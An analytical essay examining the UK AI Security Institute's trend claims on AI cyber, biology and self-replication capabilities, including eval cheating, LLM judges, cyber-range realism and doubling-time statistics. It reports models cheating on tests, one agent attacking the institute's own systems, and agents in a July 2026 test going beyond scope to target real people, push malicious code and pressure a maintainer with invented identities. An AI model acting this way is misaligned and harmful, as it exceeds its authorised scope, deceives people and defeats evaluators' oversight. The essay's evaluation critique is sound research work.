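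It would help to know which tasks the flagged runs came from, because the newest models' time horizons depend heavily on the six longest tasks. At five runs each, those tasks account for only 30 runs, so Mythos Preview's 37 flagged runs could in principle include all of them. Nothing suggests that they do, but the institute has since written that near-impossible tasks probably push models towards breaking rules, so the flagged runs may well be concentrated among the harder tasks. A table of flagged runs by task length and outcome would show whether they are, without revealing any tasks.

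Cheating would distort the trend only if it raised newer models' scores more than older ones'. The institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. But this is weak evidence, because the study covered only five recent models and none from the start of the trend. Even if all models try to cheat equally often, more capable ones may succeed more often.

Some scoring errors make models look weaker than they are. In one case, the institute set up a task wrongly, so no model could solve it. One model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. Unless the testers notice the fault, failing such a task lowers a model's score even though the task doesn't measure its ability.

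Cheating matters even though real attackers have no rules to follow, because a model that cheats has not shown the skill the task was built to measure. Breaking into the wrong system does show some hacking skill, unlike looking up the answer online. Cheating also invalidates the comparison with human time, because the institute's hours are for an expert who solves the task as intended.

### LLM judges in chemistry and biology

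The AI Security Institute uses LLM judges for answers that a program can't check. For laboratory protocols, a judge built from two grading models scores each one from 1 to 10, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. A set of judges marks the troubleshooting answers.

The institute had selected protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scores, which is better evidence than agreement between two language models. However, the Trends Report doesn't say how many protocols there were or how the institute chose them. If most had high scores, the check could show that the judge had passed bad protocols but not that it had failed good ones.

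In 2025 the institute published a statistical framework for assessing how reliable LLM judges are, but the Trends Report gives no error rate for the judges behind its own figures. A common worry about LLM judges in general is that they favour long, fluent answers, or answers written in a style like their own. Either bias would raise models' scores more than those of human experts.

The effect of judging errors on the biology claim can be estimated by treating each answer as simply right or wrong:

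measured score = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Here *p* is the true share of correct answers, *m* is the share of correct answers that the judge fails, and *f* is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Suppose both error rates are 10% for both the model and the experts. The model's measured score of 61% would then correspond to a true score of about 64%, and the experts' measured score of 38% to a true score of 35%. Equal error rates therefore make the model's lead look smaller than it is.

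Errors that favour the model are more serious. If the judge passed a fifth of the model's wrong answers and made no other mistakes, the model's true score would be about 51%, and its lead over the experts would fall from 60% to 35%. To remove the lead, the judge would have to pass 37% of the model's wrong answers while marking every expert fairly. Judging errors could therefore change the lead considerably but are unlikely to explain all of it.

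### What the cyber ranges leave out

The larger doubt about the cyber ranges is whether they are realistic. AISI describes "The Last Ones" as a network of about 20 machines in four sections. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the model has a standard set of hacking tools, and its goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

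In both ranges the model starts inside an undefended network. It is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms, so it can use noisy methods and retry after each failure. AISI lists all these limits itself, and in April 2026 it concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access.

To see how much the lack of defenders could matter, suppose that each of the 32 steps carries the same risk of detection and that detection ends the attack.

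| Risk of detection per step | Chance of finishing undetected | If 30% of undefended attempts succeed | If 60% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 30% | 60% |
| 2% | 52% | 16% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 6% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% | 2% |

A real model might act more carefully if detection had consequences, so the table probably exaggerates the effect for a given level of defence. But a more careful model would also be slower and might run out of tokens. The ranges can't measure how well a model would manage this trade-off.

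Many real networks are poorly defended, and a criminal could gain access by other means before using a model to continue the attack. For such targets, the ranges may be a fair guide to what a model could do. They support a claim about weak networks, but not about British businesses in general.

Failed attempts need equally careful reading. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower" because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial equipment. In the DIGIT article *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn called this a false negative, but also took it as a sign that the model lacked skills for complex networks. "Inconclusive" would be more accurate for the industrial part. A newer version completed the whole range within about a month.

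The institute has known about the lack of defences for some time. In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described the institute's move from public capture-the-flag tasks to its own ranges, partly because the public tasks represented defensive monitoring poorly. The talk's summary lists defensive tooling among the features of the new ranges. In April 2026 the institute said that undefended ranges would soon be too easy for distinguishing the best models or assessing trends, and in May it said that it was adding active defences. In July it still described its ranges as lacking defensive tools. Its index of posts up to late October 2026 lists no results from a defended range.

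Two other exercises came closer to real conditions. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute had models look for faults in its own cloud systems. XBOW, which sells offensive security testing, tried Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, XBOW called the model "a major advance" and found that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6. XBOW's findings independently support the institute's view that the model was a large step forward. But both exercises tested the ability to find weaknesses, and a model can be good at that without being able to get past a security team.

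### The live-internet incident

In July 2026 an AISI test accidentally brought models into contact with real people. The institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the models open internet access, mainly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 19 actions in 10 of the runs that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5, made by Anthropic, took 17 of these actions across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

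In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

This bears on external validity because it is a rare observation of a model dealing with people who could refuse. The attempts failed, which fits the view that success on an undefended range overstates what a model could do against alert defenders. This evidence is weak because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity and nobody had designed them as a test. However, they show that the models tried methods, such as deceiving people, that the ranges were not built to measure.

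The incident raises doubts about scoring too. In some runs, faulty prompts made the task seem impossible to solve without going beyond its scope. One agent also left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used, so those runs were not independent, although the usual statistics assume they are. In July, a week before the agents' actions came to light, the institute published its statement that no model was known to have cheated successfully in its reported results. It is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. Its July statement is best treated as provisional until it publishes the outcome.

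Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* reports reactions to the incident. Some observers said online that the institute should obviously not have allowed open internet access. Others were not surprised that models told to hack had hacked real systems. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, called the institute "a good group" and said its lessons from the incident were good. He also argued that refusing to test models would be foolish, because criminals will use them anyway.

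Schneier praised the decision to test and the response to the incident, not the doubling times or success rates. He also said that the models had gone well beyond the assignment but had broken no explicit prohibition. The institute counts both exceeding the assignment and breaking a prohibition as cheating, but the first is a matter of judgement unless the prompt states the limits clearly. A cheating rate therefore depends partly on how well the testers wrote the rules.

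### Would a human expert be cheaper?

Bowley's argument that a human expert would do better than Mythos Preview at "The Last Ones" has three parts.

1. A run by Mythos Preview costs about $880.
2. It succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, so a completed attack takes three or four runs and costs about $2,900 to $3,500.
3. A human expert would finish in 14 hours, at $125 to $190 an hour, for $1,750 to $2,625.

The multiplication is nearly right, although 14 hours at $190 comes to $2,660. The weaknesses are in the figures he starts from.

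Bowley derives the $880 from an Opus 4.6 run that cost about $80 and had a budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so that many tokens would cost $400. To reach $880, it would have to use 2.2 times as many. But the institute stopped both models at 100 million tokens, so the $880 figure is possible only if the Opus run used less than half of its budget or Mythos Preview used a more expensive mix of tokens.

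Bowley's figure of 14 hours for the human time is also too low by the institute's own estimate. He attributes it to the institute, but the institute's April post gives 20 hours. The table shows how changing one or two of his assumptions affects the comparison.

| Assumptions | Cost of a completed attack by the model | Cost of a human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Bowley's figures: $880 a run, 3 in 10, 14 hours | About $2,930 | $1,750 to $2,660 |
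| The same, with 20 hours | About $2,930 | $2,500 to $3,800 |
| The same, with 20 hours and 6 successes in 10 | About $1,470 | $2,500 to $3,800 |
| $400 a run, 3 in 10, 14 hours | About $1,330 | $1,750 to $2,660 |

With 20 hours, the model and the expert cost about the same. Also using the newer version's success rate, or a cost of $400 per run, makes the model cheaper. These comparisons are rough because ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but Bowley's conclusion no longer holds after small, reasonable changes to the inputs.

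His claim about speed assumes that the attempts run one after another. If a run takes about 10 hours, as he reports for Opus 4.6, an attacker could start four at once and have a 76% chance of at least one success within those 10 hours. This would be riskier on a defended network, because each failed attempt could alert the defenders. For his claim about reliability, he compares the model's measured success rate with an assumed rate for the expert.

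Bowley's criticism is stronger when he points out that most successful attacks exploit people, weak passwords and unpatched software, and that the simulated network had no monitoring. Even a correct cost comparison would not refute the institute's claim, because the institute never said that the model was cheaper than an expert. The comparison also matters less for criminals who have no expert to hire.

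### Self-replication: an average over separate steps

The self-replication figure raises a similar question about whether a model that succeeds at individual tasks could complete the whole process. The best models' 60% on RepliBench is an average over separate tasks, but to copy itself in the real world, a model would have to complete several actions in sequence without being noticed. The AI Security Institute found that the leading models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and keep their access to them.

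An average hides this pattern. Suppose a model succeeds 90%, 80%, 40% and 30% of the time at four successive stages. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, it completes all four only about 9% of the time. Progress at the easy stages can raise the average even while the hardest stage still keeps the model from finishing. In this example, improving from zero to the current success rates at the first two stages alone would raise the average from 17.5% to 60%.

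These numbers are invented, but the institute also says that models are currently unlikely to replicate themselves under real-world conditions. The rise from 5% to 60% is therefore good evidence of progress on component skills, but it does not mean that models have a 60% chance of replicating themselves.

### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

The institute's most easily misread biology figure comes from a test of writing a protocol for recovering a virus. Non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of success (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of an internet-only group.

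Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, their odds were 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives the AI group odds of 1.175, which is a probability of 1.175/2.175, or about 54%. Multiplying 20% by 4.7 would wrongly give 94%. The Trends Report doesn't give the internet group's success rate, so the true figure for the AI group is unknown.

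| Assumed success with the internet alone | Success with an AI model | Range from the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 20% | 54% | 41% to 66% |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% |

The improvement is large in every row, but the AI group's success rate could be anywhere from about one in five to more than four in five. The institute could remove this uncertainty by publishing two percentages.

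Only a laboratory test can show whether novices can carry out a feasible protocol. The institute has published no comparison group for its own laboratory studies of novices, but Hong and colleagues included one in a trial published in February 2026. Among the 153 participants, 5.2% of those with an AI model completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

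The percentages are consistent with 4 successes among 77 people in the AI group and 5 among 76 in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial can't measure the effect precisely. The odds of success in the AI group were about 0.8 times those in the internet group, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.2 to 3, so the model might have tripled the odds or cut them by four-fifths. The interval excludes a 4.7-fold increase, which suggests that the large advantage in writing protocols did not carry over to the full sequence of laboratory work.

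The two results can both be right because they measure different abilities. Writing a protocol mostly takes knowledge and organisation, and a language model can do much of it for the user. In the laboratory, people also have to handle samples, avoid contamination and notice when something has gone wrong, which a model can advise on but can't do for them.

When a task has many steps, it is also harder to detect real help from a model. If a task has five independent steps and people succeed at each 57% of the time, about 6% will complete all five. If a model raised success at each step to 65%, about 12% would finish, almost twice as many. A trial would need around 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Their participants also used models from mid-2025, so the result doesn't rule out more help from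 later ones.

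## Doubling times: how the trend is fitted and how well it holds

The institute estimates the doubling time by fitting a curve to the time horizons of the best models. Most doubts about that curve come from the institute's own caveats or from arithmetic on its published numbers. Outside statisticians have examined how METR, which developed the method, uses it, but they have not examined the institute's use.

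### From passes and failures to a time horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They describe each model's results with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a skilled human, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The number *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of *h* and *k* are those that best match the model's record.

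Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* / 4^(1/*k*). If *k* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. In METR's data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At that ratio, the institute's 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 corresponds to a 50% horizon of 64 to 96 minutes. This agrees with the Trends Report, which put the 50% horizon at over an hour by mid-2025.

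The trend is a straight line through the logarithms of the best models' horizons:

log₂ *H* = *a* + *d*/*T*

where *H* is the horizon of a model released *d* months after the start, *a* is a constant and *T* is the doubling time in months. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/*T*). A doubling time of 8 months means growth of about 2.8 times a year, and 4.7 months means about 5.9 times. Cutting the doubling time by two-fifths therefore roughly doubles the annual growth factor.

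The method does not force the growth to be exponential. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians, points out that release dates are not used to calculate the horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fits the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does.

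### From 8 months to 4.7

The doubling-time estimates of 8 months and 4.7 months differ in several ways, so the second is not simply a better measurement of the same thing. The Decoder nevertheless described the change as one of two upward revisions by the institute within a few months.

| | November 2025 estimate | February 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 8 months, as an upper bound | 4.7 months |
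| Growth in a year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| Period | Charted from early 2023 to 2025 | Since late 2024 |
| Success threshold | Same result at 50% and 80% | 80% |
| Human times | Expert estimates | Over a third timed, the rest estimated |

The success threshold explains almost none of the change, because the AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of eight months at both thresholds in November. Kwa and colleagues also found nearly equal doubling times for METR's tasks, 207 days at 50% success and 204 days at 80%.

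The period probably explains much more. If the horizon doubled every 14 months for 20 months and then every 4.7 months for the next 12, the average doubling time over the whole period would be eight months. A November report could then give eight months and a February report 4.7 months, even if the pace had not changed between them. The acceleration would be real but would have happened around the end of 2024.

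Other data support this explanation. *Import AI 452*, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), quotes Lyptus Research's doubling times of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. Both come from the same study, so shortening the period cut the doubling time by about 42%, close to the 41% difference between the institute's two figures. METR's doubling time also fell, from 207 days for the period since 2019 to 143 days for models released in 2024.

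The institute starts its trend in late 2024 because reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step, appeared then. But analysts who choose a starting point after seeing the data can make recent growth look steeper by starting just before it speeds up. The institute could show how much the starting point matters by publishing the fit for both periods, using the same tasks and human completion times.

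New models may also have contributed. According to Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 were above both of its trend lines. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the institute's November estimate could not have included it.

The task set may have changed too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the institute published in July 2026, gives the full narrow suite as 96 tasks, one more than the outside count. The study used only 70 of them, to allow comparisons with older results, which suggests that older models never attempted the other 26. The institute hasn't said which tasks it used for either doubling time.

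The Trends Report's own endpoints provide another check on the eight-month figure. The AI Security Institute reports that the 50% horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, about 28 months later. A rise from exactly 10 minutes to exactly 60 over that period would be 2.6 doublings, or one every 11 months.

This doesn't contradict the eight-month doubling time, because both endpoints are bounds. Growth at that rate would multiply the horizon by about 11 in 28 months, for example from 7 minutes to 79. The endpoints alone show only that the doubling time was about 11 months or less. The institute could resolve this by publishing the two horizons.

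### How far one model or a few tasks can move the trend

When the institute left out one model at a time, it got doubling times of 4.1 to 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. CyberScoop correctly reported this as a shift of less than a month in either direction. The range understates the uncertainty, because a new sample of models could differ from the old one by more than a single model.

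A method called the jackknife turns such results into a rough standard error:

standard error = √( (*n* − 1)/*n* × Σ(*Tᵢ* − *T̄*)² )

where *n* is the number of models, *Tᵢ* is the doubling time without model *i*, and *T̄* is the average of these values. The institute published only the highest and lowest values and did not give the number of models. If there were seven, the standard error would be between about 0.6 and 1.1 months. The 95% confidence interval would then run from 3.5 to 5.9 months at its narrowest and from 2.5 to 6.9 at its widest.

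Even the wider interval excludes eight months, so the choice of models alone probably doesn't explain the faster growth. But the calculation is rough because it uses so few models, and it leaves out errors in the tasks and human times.

METR's published interval of 166 to 240 days covers a different source of error, because Kwa and colleagues calculated it by resampling tasks and runs while keeping the same models. They had low confidence in a trend based only on 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven frontier models. The institute's 4.7-month estimate is based on a similarly short period.

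Kwa and colleagues also offer an argument in the institute's favour, which makes them more confident in the trend than in any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in difficulty for a model. If a suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for models, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate changes much less.

This protection is weaker for the suite's six longest tasks, because a model from 2023 would probably fail all of them however easy they were for their length. If they are easy for their length, mostly the newest models benefit, and growth looks faster than it is.

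The six long tasks probably had limited influence on the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025, and at that doubling time the best models would have reached about half an hour by February. If *k* is 1, a model with a half-hour horizon would complete an eight-hour task 20% of the time. Its estimated horizon would depend on its results across all task lengths, not mainly on the longest tasks.

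The long tasks matter much more for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came later and solved nearly all of them. Fitting a logistic curve can show the task length at which success declines only if the model fails some tasks. Without enough failures, a horizon of 20 hours may fit almost as well as one of 200, which is why the institute's error bars extend so far upwards for these two models. The evidence that both exceeded the earlier trends is therefore stronger than any estimate of how far they exceeded them.

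METR reached a similar limit in May 2026, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that scores were close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, so much of Mythos Preview's lead in developing exploits became visible only on newer, harder benchmarks.

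The July 2026 estimate for models released since mid-2025 is faster still, with horizons doubling every 67 to 91 days under the same token cap. At that rate, horizons would grow 16- to 44-fold in a year. But the estimate covers only about a year, and some of its models are at the limit of what the suite can measure, so it is much weaker evidence than the 4.7-month estimate.

The July results also fit the long tasks badly under the logistic curve. If *k* is 1, a model with July's 80% horizon of about two hours would complete an eight-hour task half the time. Its chance of solving all six long tasks would be less than 2%, even if every run of a given task had the same result. Mythos Preview solved all six on every run. If the two-hour figure applies to Mythos Preview, the time a task takes humans must be a poor guide to whether the model can complete it.

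### Errors in the human times

If every human completion time is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change, even if the factor is large. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

Errors that grow with task length do change the result. Suppose the estimated time is proportional to the true time raised to a power *g*:

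estimated time = *c* × (true time)^*g*

The true doubling time is then the measured one multiplied by *g*. If *g* is 1.25, a measured 4.7 months becomes about 5.9. If the estimates were right for ten-minute tasks, a *g* of 1.25 would require only a twofold overestimate for a task that really took 2 hours 40 minutes. If experts instead underestimated long tasks, with *g* at 0.8, the true doubling time would be about 3.8 months.

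METR ran into this problem when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software tasks with estimated completion times. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the annotators had underestimated how long the easiest tasks would take contractors, which made the weaker models' estimated horizons too short and the estimated growth too fast. They present this as a possible partial explanation, since the tasks also differed.

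A change in human times could therefore explain some of the fall in the institute's doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. To explain all of it, the new times would have to be proportional to the old ones raised to the power 1.7, so two tasks whose old estimates differed by a factor of 60 would now differ by a factor of more than 1,000. This is unlikely, because most of the suite still relies on estimates.

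The institute could probably test for this error without timing more people. The December chart used expert estimates, so the institute should have both an estimate and a measured time for many of the tasks it has since timed. Comparing them would give a value for *g*, which the institute could publish without describing any task.

### What the minutes mean

A common objection to time horizons is that 50% is too low a success rate, because a system that fails half the time would be useless for most jobs. The horizon shrinks quickly when a higher success rate is required, as the table shows for an invented model with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes. One column uses METR's logistic curve with *k* set to 1, and the other uses exponential decay, in which each extra minute of task length reduces the chance of success by the same proportion. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*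 (2026) compares both kinds of curve on a set of mathematical puzzles.

| Success rate | Logistic curve | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 95% | 3.4 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| 99% | 39 seconds | 56 seconds |

On the puzzles, the two curves gave similar model rankings and horizon lengths. In the table, the two 80% horizons are fairly close, but one 99% horizon is more than 40% longer than the other. METR similarly explains that it does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on methodological choices or a few broken tasks.

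The objection is reasonable for claims about what a model can reliably do. It is weaker against the doubling time, because if the curve's shape stays constant, changing the threshold divides every horizon by the same number and leaves the doubling time the same. It also matters less for the institute than for METR, because the 4.7-month figure already uses an 80% threshold. No one has shown that the trend would be the same at 99%, although METR expects it to be similar.

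At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate can also vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help an attacker a lot on the mixed tasks but probably little on those where the model always failed.

Nguyen and Fithian make a more serious criticism. They analysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models, letting the data determine how difficulty for models rises with the time humans take. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results better than METR's did on tasks left out of the fitting.

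If the institute's cyber tasks have a similar flat stretch, it could directly affect the 4.7-month figure. Extrapolating from Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the same rate gives an 80% horizon of about three minutes in late 2024 and about half an hour in February 2026. The horizons for the whole period behind the figure would then lie within the stretch where METR's tasks hardly got harder.

However, this doesn't necessarily mean the institute's growth rate is too high. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so its fitted horizons don't rise sharply when a model crosses the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian found that horizons calculated this way almost exactly matched a direct measure of the models' ability, once they put both on the same scale. The institute's trend may therefore track ability quite well even if its horizons in minutes are wrong. If so,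 "cyber ability is growing exponentially" would be a safer claim than "the length of tasks doubles every 4.7 months", although the second is much easier to understand.

A flat stretch also couldn't easily explain why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rose above the trend, because difficulty starts rising again for tasks longer than 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the pattern could change again on tasks longer than anyone has used. Only the institute can check whether its suite has a flat stretch, because the results for each task are private.

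*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that models quickly do some tasks that would take people extremely long, so the time a task takes people cannot explain every improvement in AI.

The case for using time horizons anyway is that people understand them. Peters, who measured cyber horizons in 2025, argues that their purpose is "legibility", not "definitive risk verdicts". A minister can understand a six-minute task without understanding logistic curves. But this also makes the figure easy to misuse, as when Liz Kendall treated task length as a measure of how fast models work.

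### Lyptus Research and METR

The best outside evidence on cyber tasks comes from Lyptus Research, a non-profit group in Australia. It estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, which is a month longer than the institute's figure but close enough to suggest that the trend is not an artefact of the institute's private tasks. METR's results for software tasks also agree with the institute's.

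| Source and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Success threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 80% |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times | 50% |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 50% |
| METR, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 50% |
| METR, 2024 models | 143 days | 5.9 times | 50% |
| METR, since late 2024, as calculated by the institute | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 80% |

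Adding Mythos Preview shortens the last figure to 4 months. The institute used a slightly different selection of models for its own trend.

The horizons themselves also roughly agree. With a budget of two million tokens, Lyptus estimated a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6. Applying METR's ratio between 50% and 80% horizons gives an 80% horizon of about 32 to 48 minutes. The institute's trend implies about half an hour for the same month. This is a stronger check than agreement on growth alone, although METR's ratio comes from software tasks.

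Lyptus's results also suggest that the measured growth rate depends on the tasks and human times used. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) found a doubling time of about five months across roughly five years of models. Peters later founded Lyptus, which extended that work with better data and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019. The periods are not identical, but the difference is large for work by the same researcher using the same basic method.

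Peters saw weaknesses in his first study's single attempts and AI-assisted time estimates, and in its use of hacking competitions as the source of all the longer tasks. The follow-up plan included repeated runs, professional time estimates, and tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. The final study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. Any of these changes could have altered the doubling time, and the published summaries don't separate their effects.

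Comparing horizons from different studies can be even more misleading. A line from the six minutes in Peters's first study to the three hours Lyptus reported for models released in early 2026 would give a doubling time of roughly seven weeks, but most of that apparent growth comes from the change of method.

The agreement between the institute, Lyptus and METR is good evidence against mistakes that only the institute could have made, such as a private task set that happened to favour newer models, but it can't rule out errors that all three share. They tested many of the same models with variants of the same method. All three measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and some of those times are estimates. They mostly use self-contained tasks that a program can mark, whereas real work is often harder to mark and depends on knowledge of a particular organisation. If developers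 have trained their models heavily on such self-contained tasks, all three trends could overstate progress on real attacks.

METR has some evidence about this last problem. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic. The first finding suggests that tidy tasks overstate how capable models are more than how fast they improve, but neither finding covers attacks on defended networks.

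Token budgets are another shared limitation. In the Lyptus study, a larger budget raised the estimate from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate. According to The Decoder, Lyptus's researchers suspect they are still underestimating progress. The institute may also be underestimating it, since its token cap is similarly small.

Lyptus, by contrast, has published its data, so outside statisticians could fit Nguyen and Fithian's curves to those cyber tasks and see whether the flat stretch appears there too.

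### The open-weight gap

The institute also estimates how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones, and the result depends heavily on the benchmark. The Trends Report put the gap at four months on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, and at eight months on METR's time horizons. The institute described the eight months as an upper bound.

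It suggested two reasons for the difference. Developers that trail the leading companies may train their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, in which case the four-month gap would understate the closed models' lead. Alternatively, open models may struggle more with long tasks, and both figures could then be accurate measures of different abilities.

The institute's own cyber tests, published in July 2026, show a similar split. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the cyber ranges it matched Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but it scored below Sonnet 4.5 on the range "The Last Ones", even though Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and not a leading cyber model. AISI considers the range results weaker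 evidence because it has so few ranges.

A further test of the open-weight model Kimi K3, run jointly with the American government's testing body, gave a comparable result. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Opus 4.6 had reached 16 steps in the institute's April results, so on this measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind.

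Converting a gap in months into a difference in ability also requires a doubling time. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the closed model's horizon is 1.8 times as long with a four-month gap and 3.3 times as long with an eight-month gap. The same gap in months means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster.

The institute found that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025 to between 4 and 7 months. It can measure this gap only for closed models that an open model has already matched. Neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, so the gap at that level was still unknown. If open models take a year to catch up with those two, the gap will have widened again. The institute warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps those two made.
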